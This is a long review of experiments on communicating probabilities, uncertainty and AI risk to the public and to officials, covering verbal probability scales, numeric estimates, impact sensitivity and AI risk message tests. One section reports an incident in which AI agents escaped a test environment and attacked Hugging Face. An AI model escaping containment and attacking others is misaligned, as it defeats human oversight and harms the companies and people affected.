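British ministers have expressed probabilities about AI in words, such as "almost certain" and "pretty low-probability". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings in a table, where "very likely" means over 90%, "likely" over 66%, "unlikely" under 33%, "very unlikely" under 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" under 1%.

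The table does little to help readers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors meant. For "very likely", 3% of those without the table gave a range wholly above 90%, compared with 6% of those who had seen the table and could reopen it with a click.

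Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the scale, taking "very likely" as less likely than the authors intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same pattern in all 25 of its samples, from 24 countries. A minister who calls the risk of an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" may therefore alarm people more than the number would.

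The remedy is to print the number beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that this raised agreement with the IPCC's meaning from 27% to 40% in the international study. People who had only a link to the table opened it one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 924 people, using the scale of probability terms that American intelligence agencies use. They measured how far the range each reader assigned to a term overlapped with the official range. The overlap averaged 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. A link to the table and a pop-up box on mouseover helped much less. Busy legislators are therefore unlikely to look up a definition in an appendix or glossary.

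Organisations also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, on which "likely" means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 60% to 90% for NATO and 66% to 100% for the IPCC. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that readers understood such words better when the definitions were based on how people already use them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts agreement at around 40% for a scale of this kind and 26% for the IPCC's.

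Scales of this kind don't suit very small risks. A 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe and a 1-in-10-million chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", and adding "(less than 1%)" doesn't distinguish them. Everyday words are even less suitable for such risks. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, reports that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average.

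### Numeric probabilities and national security officials

Intelligence agencies have long preferred to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers, partly because they fear that a number such as 65% will make a guess look scientific and encourage officials to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether that fear was justified with 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers around the rank of colonel.

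The officials read invented proposals, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some officials read that analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in the building, and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were. Others read the same estimates as 65% and 80%. The officials then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

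Giving officials numbers instead of words made them more cautious. Among the 199 who read only the hostage proposal, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting was higher with numbers, at 4.11 compared with 3.14. Among the other 208 officials, who read three proposals, support for acting was only 0.1 points lower with numbers, which could easily be chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, it was 0.45 points lower.

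Participants who saw numbers were slightly, though not significantly, more confident in their decisions, so confusion doesn't seem to explain their caution. A simpler explanation is that numbers let people do arithmetic. "Likely" and "very likely" sound like good odds, but multiplying 0.65 by 0.8 gives the raid only a 52% chance of saving anyone. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether officials were weighing the risk more carefully or were just reluctant to act on numbers.

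That distinction matters for AI because the effect was on support for whatever action someone had proposed. If officials are reluctant to act on numbers, a numeric probability of catastrophe could make them hesitate to pass a new safety law as readily as to approve a dangerous system. The proposals gave single percentages, so the experiment can't show how ranges would have affected support.

In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were 14% less accurate, by a standard measure of error, than those who chose from seven phrases. Their answers were closer to 0% or 100% than their knowledge justified. The worst estimators accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, and there was no significant gap among the better half.

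So numbers may help the officials who receive an estimate but harm some of the experts who produce it. Training could reduce the harm. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

### Keeping the interval in the familiar unit

People who convert a figure into a familiar unit tend to drop its interval because each comparison conveys only one number. For example, an estimate of five hours, with an interval of two to twenty hours, becomes "a morning's work". To keep the interval, the writer would also need a comparison for each end, perhaps a long film for two hours and half a working week for twenty. Three unrelated comparisons would hide the fact that the upper end is ten times the lower.

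All three values are better given in one unit, as in "tasks that take a person about five hours (between two and twenty hours)". This wording puts the estimate first and states both ends of the range, the format that reduced trust least in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. It also avoids the false precision of minutes.

If the conversion rate is fixed, the writer can convert both ends of the uncertainty range in the same way as the estimate. Sometimes this reverses their order. For example, a doubling time of four to eight months means growth of between 2.8-fold and eightfold a year, with the longer doubling time giving the lower growth figure.

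When the conversion rate is itself uncertain, the interval has to get wider. Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours, give or take a factor of three, and an hour of that person's work costs $60, give or take a factor of two. The task costs about $600. If the two errors are independent and both factors describe 95% intervals, the combined factor is roughly

exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 3.7

so the cost is between about $160 and $2,200. A writer who carried over only the uncertainty in the hours would give $200 to $1,800, which is too narrow.

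### How strong the knowledge is

An uncertainty interval can be narrow even when the evidence behind it is poor. If a nuclear engineer's model and a survey of AI experts both gave a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, a few months of research could change the survey's figure far more than the engineer's. A legislator who knows this has a reason to pay for the research before choosing a policy, or to choose one she can reverse.

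Researchers in risk science, the study of how to assess and manage risks, therefore recommend stating how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tests of bias in AI hiring tools. It found that researchers reported results without any estimate of variability 75% of the time. It suggests grading the knowledge as strong, moderate or weak, based on factors such as the data, the methods and the main assumptions. The grade doesn't measure the assessor's skill, since even a careful assessor may have little evidence.

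Wilson and colleagues also recommend giving a judged probability as a range and comparing it with coin flips. A range of 25% to 50% runs from the chance of two heads in two flips to the chance of heads in one. For smaller risks, 10% is slightly less than the chance of three heads in a row, and 0.1% is about the chance of ten in a row. Coin flips therefore let readers distinguish estimates that the plane-crash comparison does not, although readers may not feel how much rarer ten heads in a row is than three.

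Grades such as "weak" could turn out to be as ambiguous as "likely", and their effect on trust is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect of doubt about the number itself, not about the quality of the evidence. Wilson's team says that its proposed report card for AI risks still needs testing. An adviser can avoid the ambiguity by describing the evidence instead of grading it: "The 5% is the middle answer in a survey that 17% of the researchers returned. No accident record or tested model supports it."

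## What has been tested with AI risk messages

A few experiments and campaign tests have used messages about AI. The researchers mostly wanted to know what makes people worry about AI or act on that worry, so they varied the story far more often than the numbers.

### A forecast of job losses

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, varied how they presented a number. They ran seven online experiments in China, each with 260 to 322 people. Nearly everyone read the same invented forecast, that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group then read a list of the industries that would lose jobs. Another read the same list with a percentage beside each industry, such as 8% for logistics and 7% for manufacturing, adding up to 58%.

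People who saw the percentages felt less threatened by AI in all seven experiments. In the six that compared only these two groups, the gap was 0.39 to 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. People who saw the percentages also supported AI research more and were more willing to recommend jobs that AI might take over, such as administrative clerk, to a friend (3.70 against 3.17 out of 7). In one experiment, they felt less threatened even though their forecast was slightly worse than the other group's (59% instead of 58%).

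Wu and colleagues explain this by saying that people add up the items in a plain list, so more industries feel like more evidence, but average the items when each has a percentage. Confusing wording could be a simpler explanation. In the English translation of one experiment, "28% of replaced positions" come from the service industry and 30% from all other industries. Those two groups cover every job, so the shares should add up to 100%. A reader might instead conclude that AI will replace 28% of service jobs and 30% of other jobs. That would be about 29% of all jobs, half the headline figure, so the reader could reasonably feel less threatened. The original Chinese may be clearer.

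The experiments also hint that larger percentages may not make people more worried. The average threat score was 4.27 when the text listed seven industries at 7% to 10% each, and 4.24 when it listed two at 28% and 30%, roughly triple the percentages. The comparison is weak because these were separate experiments with different people, and the number of industries changed too.

An adviser breaking down a total can avoid the confusion by using the same denominator for every figure, as in "Of every 100 jobs, AI would replace 58, including 8 in logistics and 7 in manufacturing."

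Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and Song that is closer to the results evaluators publish. In it, an AI system completed eight out of ten tasks. People trusted the system more when they read that it had an 80% success rate than when they read that it had a 20% error rate.

### Victims and statistics

People who campaign on AI risk often have to choose between citing statistics and telling one person's story. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment Tabi Ward led on this choice for her honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one following a single victim and one using statistics to describe the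 scale of the problem.

Every story raised concern, and stories with a victim raised it by 0.06 points more. That difference would be tiny on the five- or seven-point scales surveys normally use, but chance alone would seldom produce it in a sample this large (p = 0.016).

The post's text attributes the extra concern to readers finding the victim stories more vivid, but a caption under one of its charts says they found them less vivid. The caption is probably a mistake, because the statistics support the text. The indirect effect through vividness lowers concern by 0.04 points for the statistical stories, as expected if those stories were less vivid and vividness raises concern. The caption could be right only if vivid stories made people less worried.

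The post also says that vividness fully explains the effect, which is too strong. The estimated effect that vividness doesn't explain is 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03, so it could be as large as the whole effect. The researchers also didn't randomise vividness separately, and something else about the victim stories may have made them both more vivid and more worrying.

The experiment varied whether a message described a victim or gave statistics, but not the size of the statistics, so it can't show whether readers would have worried more about a million victims than about a thousand. A story about one victim can't convey that difference, since it reads the same however many others there are.

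The post then recommends "compelling analogies", such as describing many copies of an AI system as a "population" of billions. A population is a familiar unit, but the experiment didn't test any familiar units. The most compelling story, about a nerve agent designed by an AI system, was also the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of drawing on news reports.

### Everyday harms and extinction

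Campaigners also disagree on which AI risks to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

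Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Vivid personal stories didn't always help. In one of the lowest-scoring messages, a speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

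Picking the best and worst of each set ranks the themes against each other but doesn't show whether any of the 18 messages would move people to act. One theme would have come first even if none of them did. The study also had no control group that saw no message, and people aren't very good at predicting what they will do. In the paper's focus groups, participants seldom connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain, which points to a problem with the top-ranked theme. Staff at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper, and they were looking for themes for a public campaign.

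The ranking also does not isolate the effect of concreteness. Losing a job is easier to picture than human extinction, but it is also more probable and more familiar from the news. To test concreteness alone, a researcher would have to describe the same risk abstractly to one group and concretely to another.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people dismiss talk of extinction to protect themselves from thoughts of death, but concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Results from a Zurich study are hard to reconcile with this idea. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in one experiment. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or read nothing. ChatGPT had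 rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items differed in content but not in tone.

People who read headlines about existential risk from AI rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether such headlines crowd out worry about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as some critics say.

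| Effect of existential-risk headlines | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

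The significance levels in the table are adjusted for the large number of tests. Only the −0.42 result supports the critics, and it just missed the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.051). The third study did not replicate it. That study's coefficient and p-value imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.4 unlikely in that sample. The two studies differed in ways that might matter, since half of the earlier sample was British and each participant rated one statement instead of all of them. The title's "do not distract" is slightly stronger than this evidence supports, but a large distraction effect looks improbable.

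These experiments varied the subject of the news. Nobody compared an extinction headline that gave a 5% probability with one that gave 20%.

### A real incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it.

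In the first round in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. The firm calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

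This was message testing, not a controlled trial. Engagious gives no number of participants, scores or sponsor, and doesn't say whether it assigned people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a different mix of people in the room, could have contributed to the result.

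Still, the participants may have had good reason to change their minds. An actual attack is stronger evidence that AI systems can escape a test environment than a chief executive's opinion is. But the incident doesn't show how often such escapes happen, or how likely one is to lead to catastrophe. A legislator who hears only the story could conclude that the risk is 5% or 50%. The first round also suggests that whether people worry about catastrophe may matter less to policy than campaigners assume, because participants supported all six proposed regulations either way.

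### Making a distant risk personal

A familiar unit is supposed to bring a remote quantity closer to the reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger way of doing that, with funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Michigan. They used AI to help participants write stories about cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, but did not test stories about AI risk. Participants first answered questions about their lives. The system then wrote the opening of a story in which the event happened to them, and suggested phrases as they continued it. In the science version, for example, a participant learned she would have to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants.

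The researchers compared this with reading a story written by an expert and with using the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The two experiments had 1,007 and 894 participants.

| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
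| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10, not significant | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose strongly only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because science funding divides Americans more. They also increased the number of policy questions from two to seven between the experiments, so better measurement could explain part of the difference. Making an AI risk feel closer to a legislator won't necessarily change her vote.

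The personal story had almost no effect on policy support among people who already knew something about science funding. Members of a committee that has studied AI for a year may also respond less to such stories than the public does.

The stories gave participants no information about how likely the event was. A satellite attack could feel closer after six minutes of writing even if its true probability was negligible.

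### Warnings about chatbots

All of these messages aimed to raise concern or build support for a policy. A chatbot warning is meant instead to help people decide when to rely on the chatbot. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested such warnings with 500 American adults who read sample conversations about health. One group saw only the standard line that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Some cards covered general risks and others covered health risks. Some groups also read an explanation of how language models produce errors.

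The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it further than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI for a health question. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several people wrote that they would now check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

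Without the cards, people who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted it most. The cards reduced their trust more than other people's, bringing it closer to the trust of those who knew more. This result comes closer to a test of accuracy than any other in this research. Zhou and colleagues regard it as a correction of misplaced trust, which is plausible, but better-informed people can also trust a system too much or too little, and the study didn't check whether anyone's trust matched how often the AI was right.

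The examples on the cards made the risks concrete but also led to new misunderstandings. One participant read an example about privacy and concluded that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Another took a chatbot's reference to a user's age as proof that it was secretly collecting data.

None of the cards gave an error rate. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm, because people can ask a language model anything. That is true across all possible questions, but an evaluator can measure how often a model errs on a fixed set of medical questions, and could test whether telling people that figure helps them more than a list of dangers does. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention partly funded the study, and one author sits on an expert council at OpenAI.

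### Concern and accuracy

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Estimates rose most among those who had known least about the subject.

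The event clearly raised concern, but nobody can say whether it made the audience's estimates more accurate. The audience began above the median of 5% that machine-learning researchers gave in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and then moved further from it. However, that median isn't a correct answer, and the researchers answered a different question, without the condition that development is unimpeded. Experts seem harder to move. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read texts on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to establish that the texts had any effect.

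A message can make people more concerned without making their beliefs more accurate, and vice versa. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 50% of hour-long tasks, but one legislator thinks the rate is 20% and another thinks it is 80%. An alarming story might raise both guesses by 15 points, while a briefing they understood and believed would correct both.

| Guess at the success rate | Before | After the story | After the briefing |
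|---|---|---|---|
| First legislator | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Second legislator | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Average guess | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Average error | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |

A researcher who measured only the average guess would conclude that the story worked and the briefing did nothing.

Research on AI messages gives some support to the idea that closeness and vivid detail raise concern, mostly by modest amounts. But none of these studies gave people the same AI figure in two units, and none varied the size of a figure while keeping the rest of the message the same, so they can't show whether "hours of human work" helps anyone tell a strong system from a weak one.

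Such a test would be fairly easy to run because many evaluation results, unlike the probability of extinction, have a correct value. A researcher could describe a system that succeeds at 50% of hour-long tasks to some people and one that succeeds at 90% to others. Within each group, half would read the percentage and half would read how many tasks someone would have to redo in an eight-hour day (about four or about one). Everyone would estimate how many of 20 such tasks the system would fail (the correct answers are 10 and 2) and rate how much they would rely on it. The familiar unit would have helped if it made the estimates more accurate and widened the gap between the ratings of the two systems. The test would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that was wider by 0.3 standard deviations. That is fewer people than Ward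 recruited.

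## Experiments with legislators and officials

A researcher can recruit 1,400 members of the public online within days, but officials are much harder to reach. For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) emailed 227,721 American local government employees, and fewer than 1% (1,713) took part. Experiments with officials are therefore rare and mostly small, and the people who volunteer for them probably care more about evidence than their colleagues do. The main experiments are also about subjects other than AI, as was the study in which national security officials became more cautious when they saw numeric probabilities. They still give some idea of whether results from the public also hold for policymakers.

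### The value officials put on impact

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, directly measured how sensitive officials were to the size of a programme's impact. The 191 participants worked at 22 US federal agencies, in jobs that involve producing, interpreting or acting on evidence about government programmes. They were fairly senior, with the most common pay grade being 14 on a scale that ends at 15. Many knew that the researchers had chosen them for their work with evidence, which gave them an extra reason to pay attention to the numbers.

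Each official read descriptions of six invented programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Separate bullet points stated how many people the programme reached, what it achieved and how long the effect lasted. All three facts were favourable in the best version of a programme, and one of them was much worse in each of the other versions. The best version had 1,000 times the impact of the worst. Toma and Bell assigned the versions at random. For each programme, the official chose the highest cost at which her department should still fund it, from a list running from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

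They measured impact in person-years. Suppose a programme reaches one million people and gets an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a community group. One in 100 of those who click joins, and the effect lasts a year. The impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1, or 1,000 person-years.

To summarise how strongly the officials' valuations followed impact, Toma and Bell estimated an elasticity, the number e in the formula

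value = constant × impact^e

An official with an elasticity (e) of 1 offers twice the money for twice the impact, while one with an elasticity of 0 ignores impact. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised its value to them by about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26). A programme with 1,000 times the impact was worth only about ten times as much to them.

*Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the federal office that ran the survey, gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45. It also states that value rises by 33% when impact rises by 100%, as does the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* This proportional scaling works only for small changes. A 1% rise in impact raises value by about 0.33%, but a doubling raises it by 26%, not 33%, and the error is much larger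 for a thousandfold increase.

An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. A department with a fixed budget can't pay 1,000 times as much for a programme that is 1,000 times as good, and an official may want to launch a programme for reasons unrelated to its size. Toma and Bell reply that a change of layout alone raised the elasticity, which wouldn't happen if the original answers had fully reflected what the officials wanted. In a separate survey of 250 members of the public, the typical respondent also said value should rise tenfold when impact does.

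Officials responded most to how long an effect lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58, compared with 0.24 for the number of people reached. When Toma and Bell repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public, people responded slightly more to the number reached (0.32) than to duration (0.26). Toma and Bell suggest that days and years are easier to digest, which would support using familiar units, but if that explained the officials' responses, the public should have shown the same pattern.

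The public's overall elasticity was 0.21. The World Bank article calls the public "markedly less sensitive" than the officials, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Officials who read about programmes in their own policy area were more sensitive than those who read about unfamiliar ones. Toma and Bell didn't assign officials to these two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is discouraging for AI, since few legislators specialise in it.

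### Two decision aids

Toma and Bell also tested two decision aids, or ways of laying out information to help officials use it. The side-by-side aid showed two variants of the same programme on one screen. The other aid was a calculator that showed each cost on the list as a cost per person helped per year. For the programme with 1,000 person-years of impact, it would show $1,000 beside a cost of $1 million. The calculator used only numbers the officials already had.

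| Layout | Elasticity, officials | Officials' value if impact doubles | Officials' value if impact rises 1,000-fold | Elasticity, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | up 26% | 10 times | 0.21 |
| Side by side | 0.59 | up 51% | 59 times | 0.46 |
| Calculator | 0.53 | up 44% | 39 times | 0.38 |
| Both together | not tested | – | – | 0.60 |

The side-by-side layout (p = 0.001) and the calculator (p = 0.024) both had clear effects on officials, and the difference between their effects could be due to chance. The gains were about as large among the public. This is probably the best evidence that format effects found in the public can carry over to officials.

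The calculator divides each programme's cost by that programme's own results, unlike the cost per citizen, which divides every cost by the same population. Two programmes that each cost $1 million could therefore come out at $1,000 and $100,000 per person helped.

The aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials put on weak programmes. Officials valued the best programmes about the same with or without an aid. The side-by-side layout always paired the best version with a worse one. Officials easily saw which was better, but they still barely distinguished among the three worse versions. The layout might therefore be less helpful to a legislator comparing two mediocre options.

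Officials who had just used either aid were no more sensitive to impact when they judged the next programme without it, so Toma and Bell recommend building the aids into briefings rather than using them for training. The Office of Evaluation Sciences adds that departments could decide on several proposals on the same day to make them easier to compare.

A side-by-side table would be simple to produce for AI evaluations. An adviser could compare last year's best model with this year's, keeping the tasks, success rate and software the same. A calculator for AI policy would be much harder to build, because it needs an estimate of what the policy achieves. Suppose an inspection scheme costs $100 million. That is $100 million per percentage point if the scheme lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one point, but $10 billion per point if it lowers the chance by a hundredth of a point. Nobody knows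 which is closer, and a calculator would make either guess look better supported than it is.

### One result in several units

Spohn and colleagues came closest to testing units on officials. In November 2025, their participants imagined working for a fictional city and chose between pairs of invented programmes, described in tables that could include 15 kinds of information, such as cost, sample size and political support. In this conjoint experiment, the researchers randomised each row separately so they could estimate how much it affected the choice.

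One row of the table gave the programme's result in a randomly chosen form. In the housing version, where the city's eviction rate was 6%, a large effect meant a fall to 4.5%. The row could show this as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, 25% or half a standard deviation. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the percentage change than when they saw percentage points or standard deviations. They had read the 6% baseline in the instructions, so they could have converted one form into another.

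That difference was larger than the effect of many facts about the programmes. Officials were 5.7 points more likely to recommend a cheap programme than an expensive one, and 8.9 points more likely to recommend one with favourable politics than one with unfavourable politics. Whether the evidence came from a randomised experiment or a focus group made a difference of only 2.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

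Local officials seem to react to relative changes much as the public and health professionals did in medical studies. But the experiment measured recommendations, so it can't show whether officials understood the percentage change better or were just more impressed by it.

Whether the table gave costs per participant or in total mattered little. The costs in the housing example were small, such as $20 per participant or $2,000 in all, and people can tell such sums from larger ones without help. The result is therefore little evidence about costs in the billions, and it need not contradict the experiments in which people judged spending better when it was given per household than as a national total.

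Officials also rated programmes with large effects as better tested, by about a third of a standard deviation, although the size of an effect doesn't show how well it was tested. Policymakers could likewise trust an impressive AI figure more than the evidence behind it warrants. Only 2.5% of the sample, or about 43 people, held elected office, and all the choices were hypothetical.

### Updating on uncertain evidence

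Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether officials pay attention to confidence intervals. They analysed answers from 378 people, mostly recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth of the recruits were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

Participants first estimated how much a programme such as school meals would raise enrolment, by spreading probability over a range of outcomes. They then saw invented results from two studies, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and estimated again.

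How far someone ought to move depends on how uncertain she was and how uncertain the new result is. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the share of the distance she should cover is

k = (her variance) / (her variance + the new result's variance)

Suppose an official expects AI help to raise novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a trial then reports a gain of 30 points. If the trial's standard error is 5 points, k is 25/50, so she should move her estimate halfway to the trial's result, to 20 points. If the standard error is 15 points, k is 25/250, so she should move it a tenth of the way, to 12 points.

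Vivalt and Coville found that people took too little account of how precise a result was, though this was statistically significant in only one of their three main tests. They had stronger evidence that people revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. Together, these two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence warranted, and to be too sure of it. The study detected no difference in either bias between the three professional groups, but policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers while knowing less about the programmes.

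It isn't obvious which AI figures policymakers would see as good news. A longer time horizon could please a minister for industry but worry a minister for security, so the same bias might push their judgments in opposite directions.

In a further experiment, Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. That supports writing "3 of 10 runs" rather than a percentage with a range. A count like this wouldn't work for METR's time horizons, though, because much of their uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

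Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, also found that officials take sample size into account. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mainly mayors, to predict how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then offered to sell them the result of a real study. The officials paid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, offering the equivalent of about $36 on average. They offered more for larger studies and changed their estimates more after seeing those studies' results, but about a quarter of officials didn't change their estimates.

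Spohn's local officials, by contrast, were only 3.2 points more likely to recommend a programme tested on 5,000 people than one tested on 20. The Brazilian officials learned only a study's location and sample size before deciding what to pay, while Spohn's American officials had up to 15 rows to read. Officials may well overlook the sample size in a full table. However, in Spohn's pilots, tables with fewer than ten rows gave much the same results as tables with more than twenty, so shortening a briefing might help only if it were made very short.

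### A disappointing trial

Officials may also draw conclusions about testing in general from one surprising result. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) reports a study of 143 people, mainly US state treasury staff, who had registered for a conference. Many of their offices promote college savings accounts, sometimes by paying a small sum into each new one. The participants predicted the results of an Illinois pilot that had emailed each of four offers ($0, $10, $50 and $100) to 1,875 people.

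About 5% of the people offered nothing, or 94 people, were expected to open an account, but only one did. The $10 offer attracted no one, the $50 offer two people and the $100 offer one.

A random half of the staff saw these results. They lowered their forecasts for a larger trial and, in a hypothetical budget, moved money from expanding the scheme to testing other ideas. They also seemed less interested in research, putting their interest in a meeting about joint experiments at 60%, compared with 67% among those who hadn't seen the results, and clicking less often on links about how trials work (4% against 11%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and their budget choices suggested more interest in testing, so it is too early to conclude that a disappointing AI evaluation would put officials off evaluations.

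The larger trial also shows that the same result can look very different as a ratio and as an absolute difference. Of 150,000 people emailed, 21 opened an account, and none of them were in the one group offered no money. If the four groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce that split about once in 400 trials, so the money probably had some effect. As a ratio, the improvement is infinite. As an absolute difference, it is about 0.02 percentage points, or one account for every 5,400 offers. Briscese and List reasonably call the scheme ineffective.

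### Elected politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than other people to stick with a policy because they had already invested in it. The politicians' willingness to take risks also depended strongly on how the researchers framed the options. Although politicians often change wording for effect themselves, the study found no sign that they were better than the public at recognising when only the wording had changed. Whether a briefing gives a safety filter's success rate or its failure rate could therefore influence politicians as well as voters.

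Politicians also misread figures that conflict with their views. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing public and private providers of services. The figures had a correct interpretation, but politicians' attitudes to privatisation influenced which provider they thought had done better. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but it increased it. In later experiments by Christensen and Moynihan, asking politicians to justify their judgements made them rely more on their existing attitudes.

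Hjort and colleagues found little sign of such bias in Brazil, although their estimates were imprecise. The subject may explain the difference, since early childhood programmes probably divide politicians less than privatisation does. If so, a clear unit would help legislators most before the parties take sides on AI.

These experiments all recorded politicians' answers to questions, but Hjort and colleagues also ran one that measured what governments did. At a convention for mayors, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked municipal officials whether their town sent such letters.

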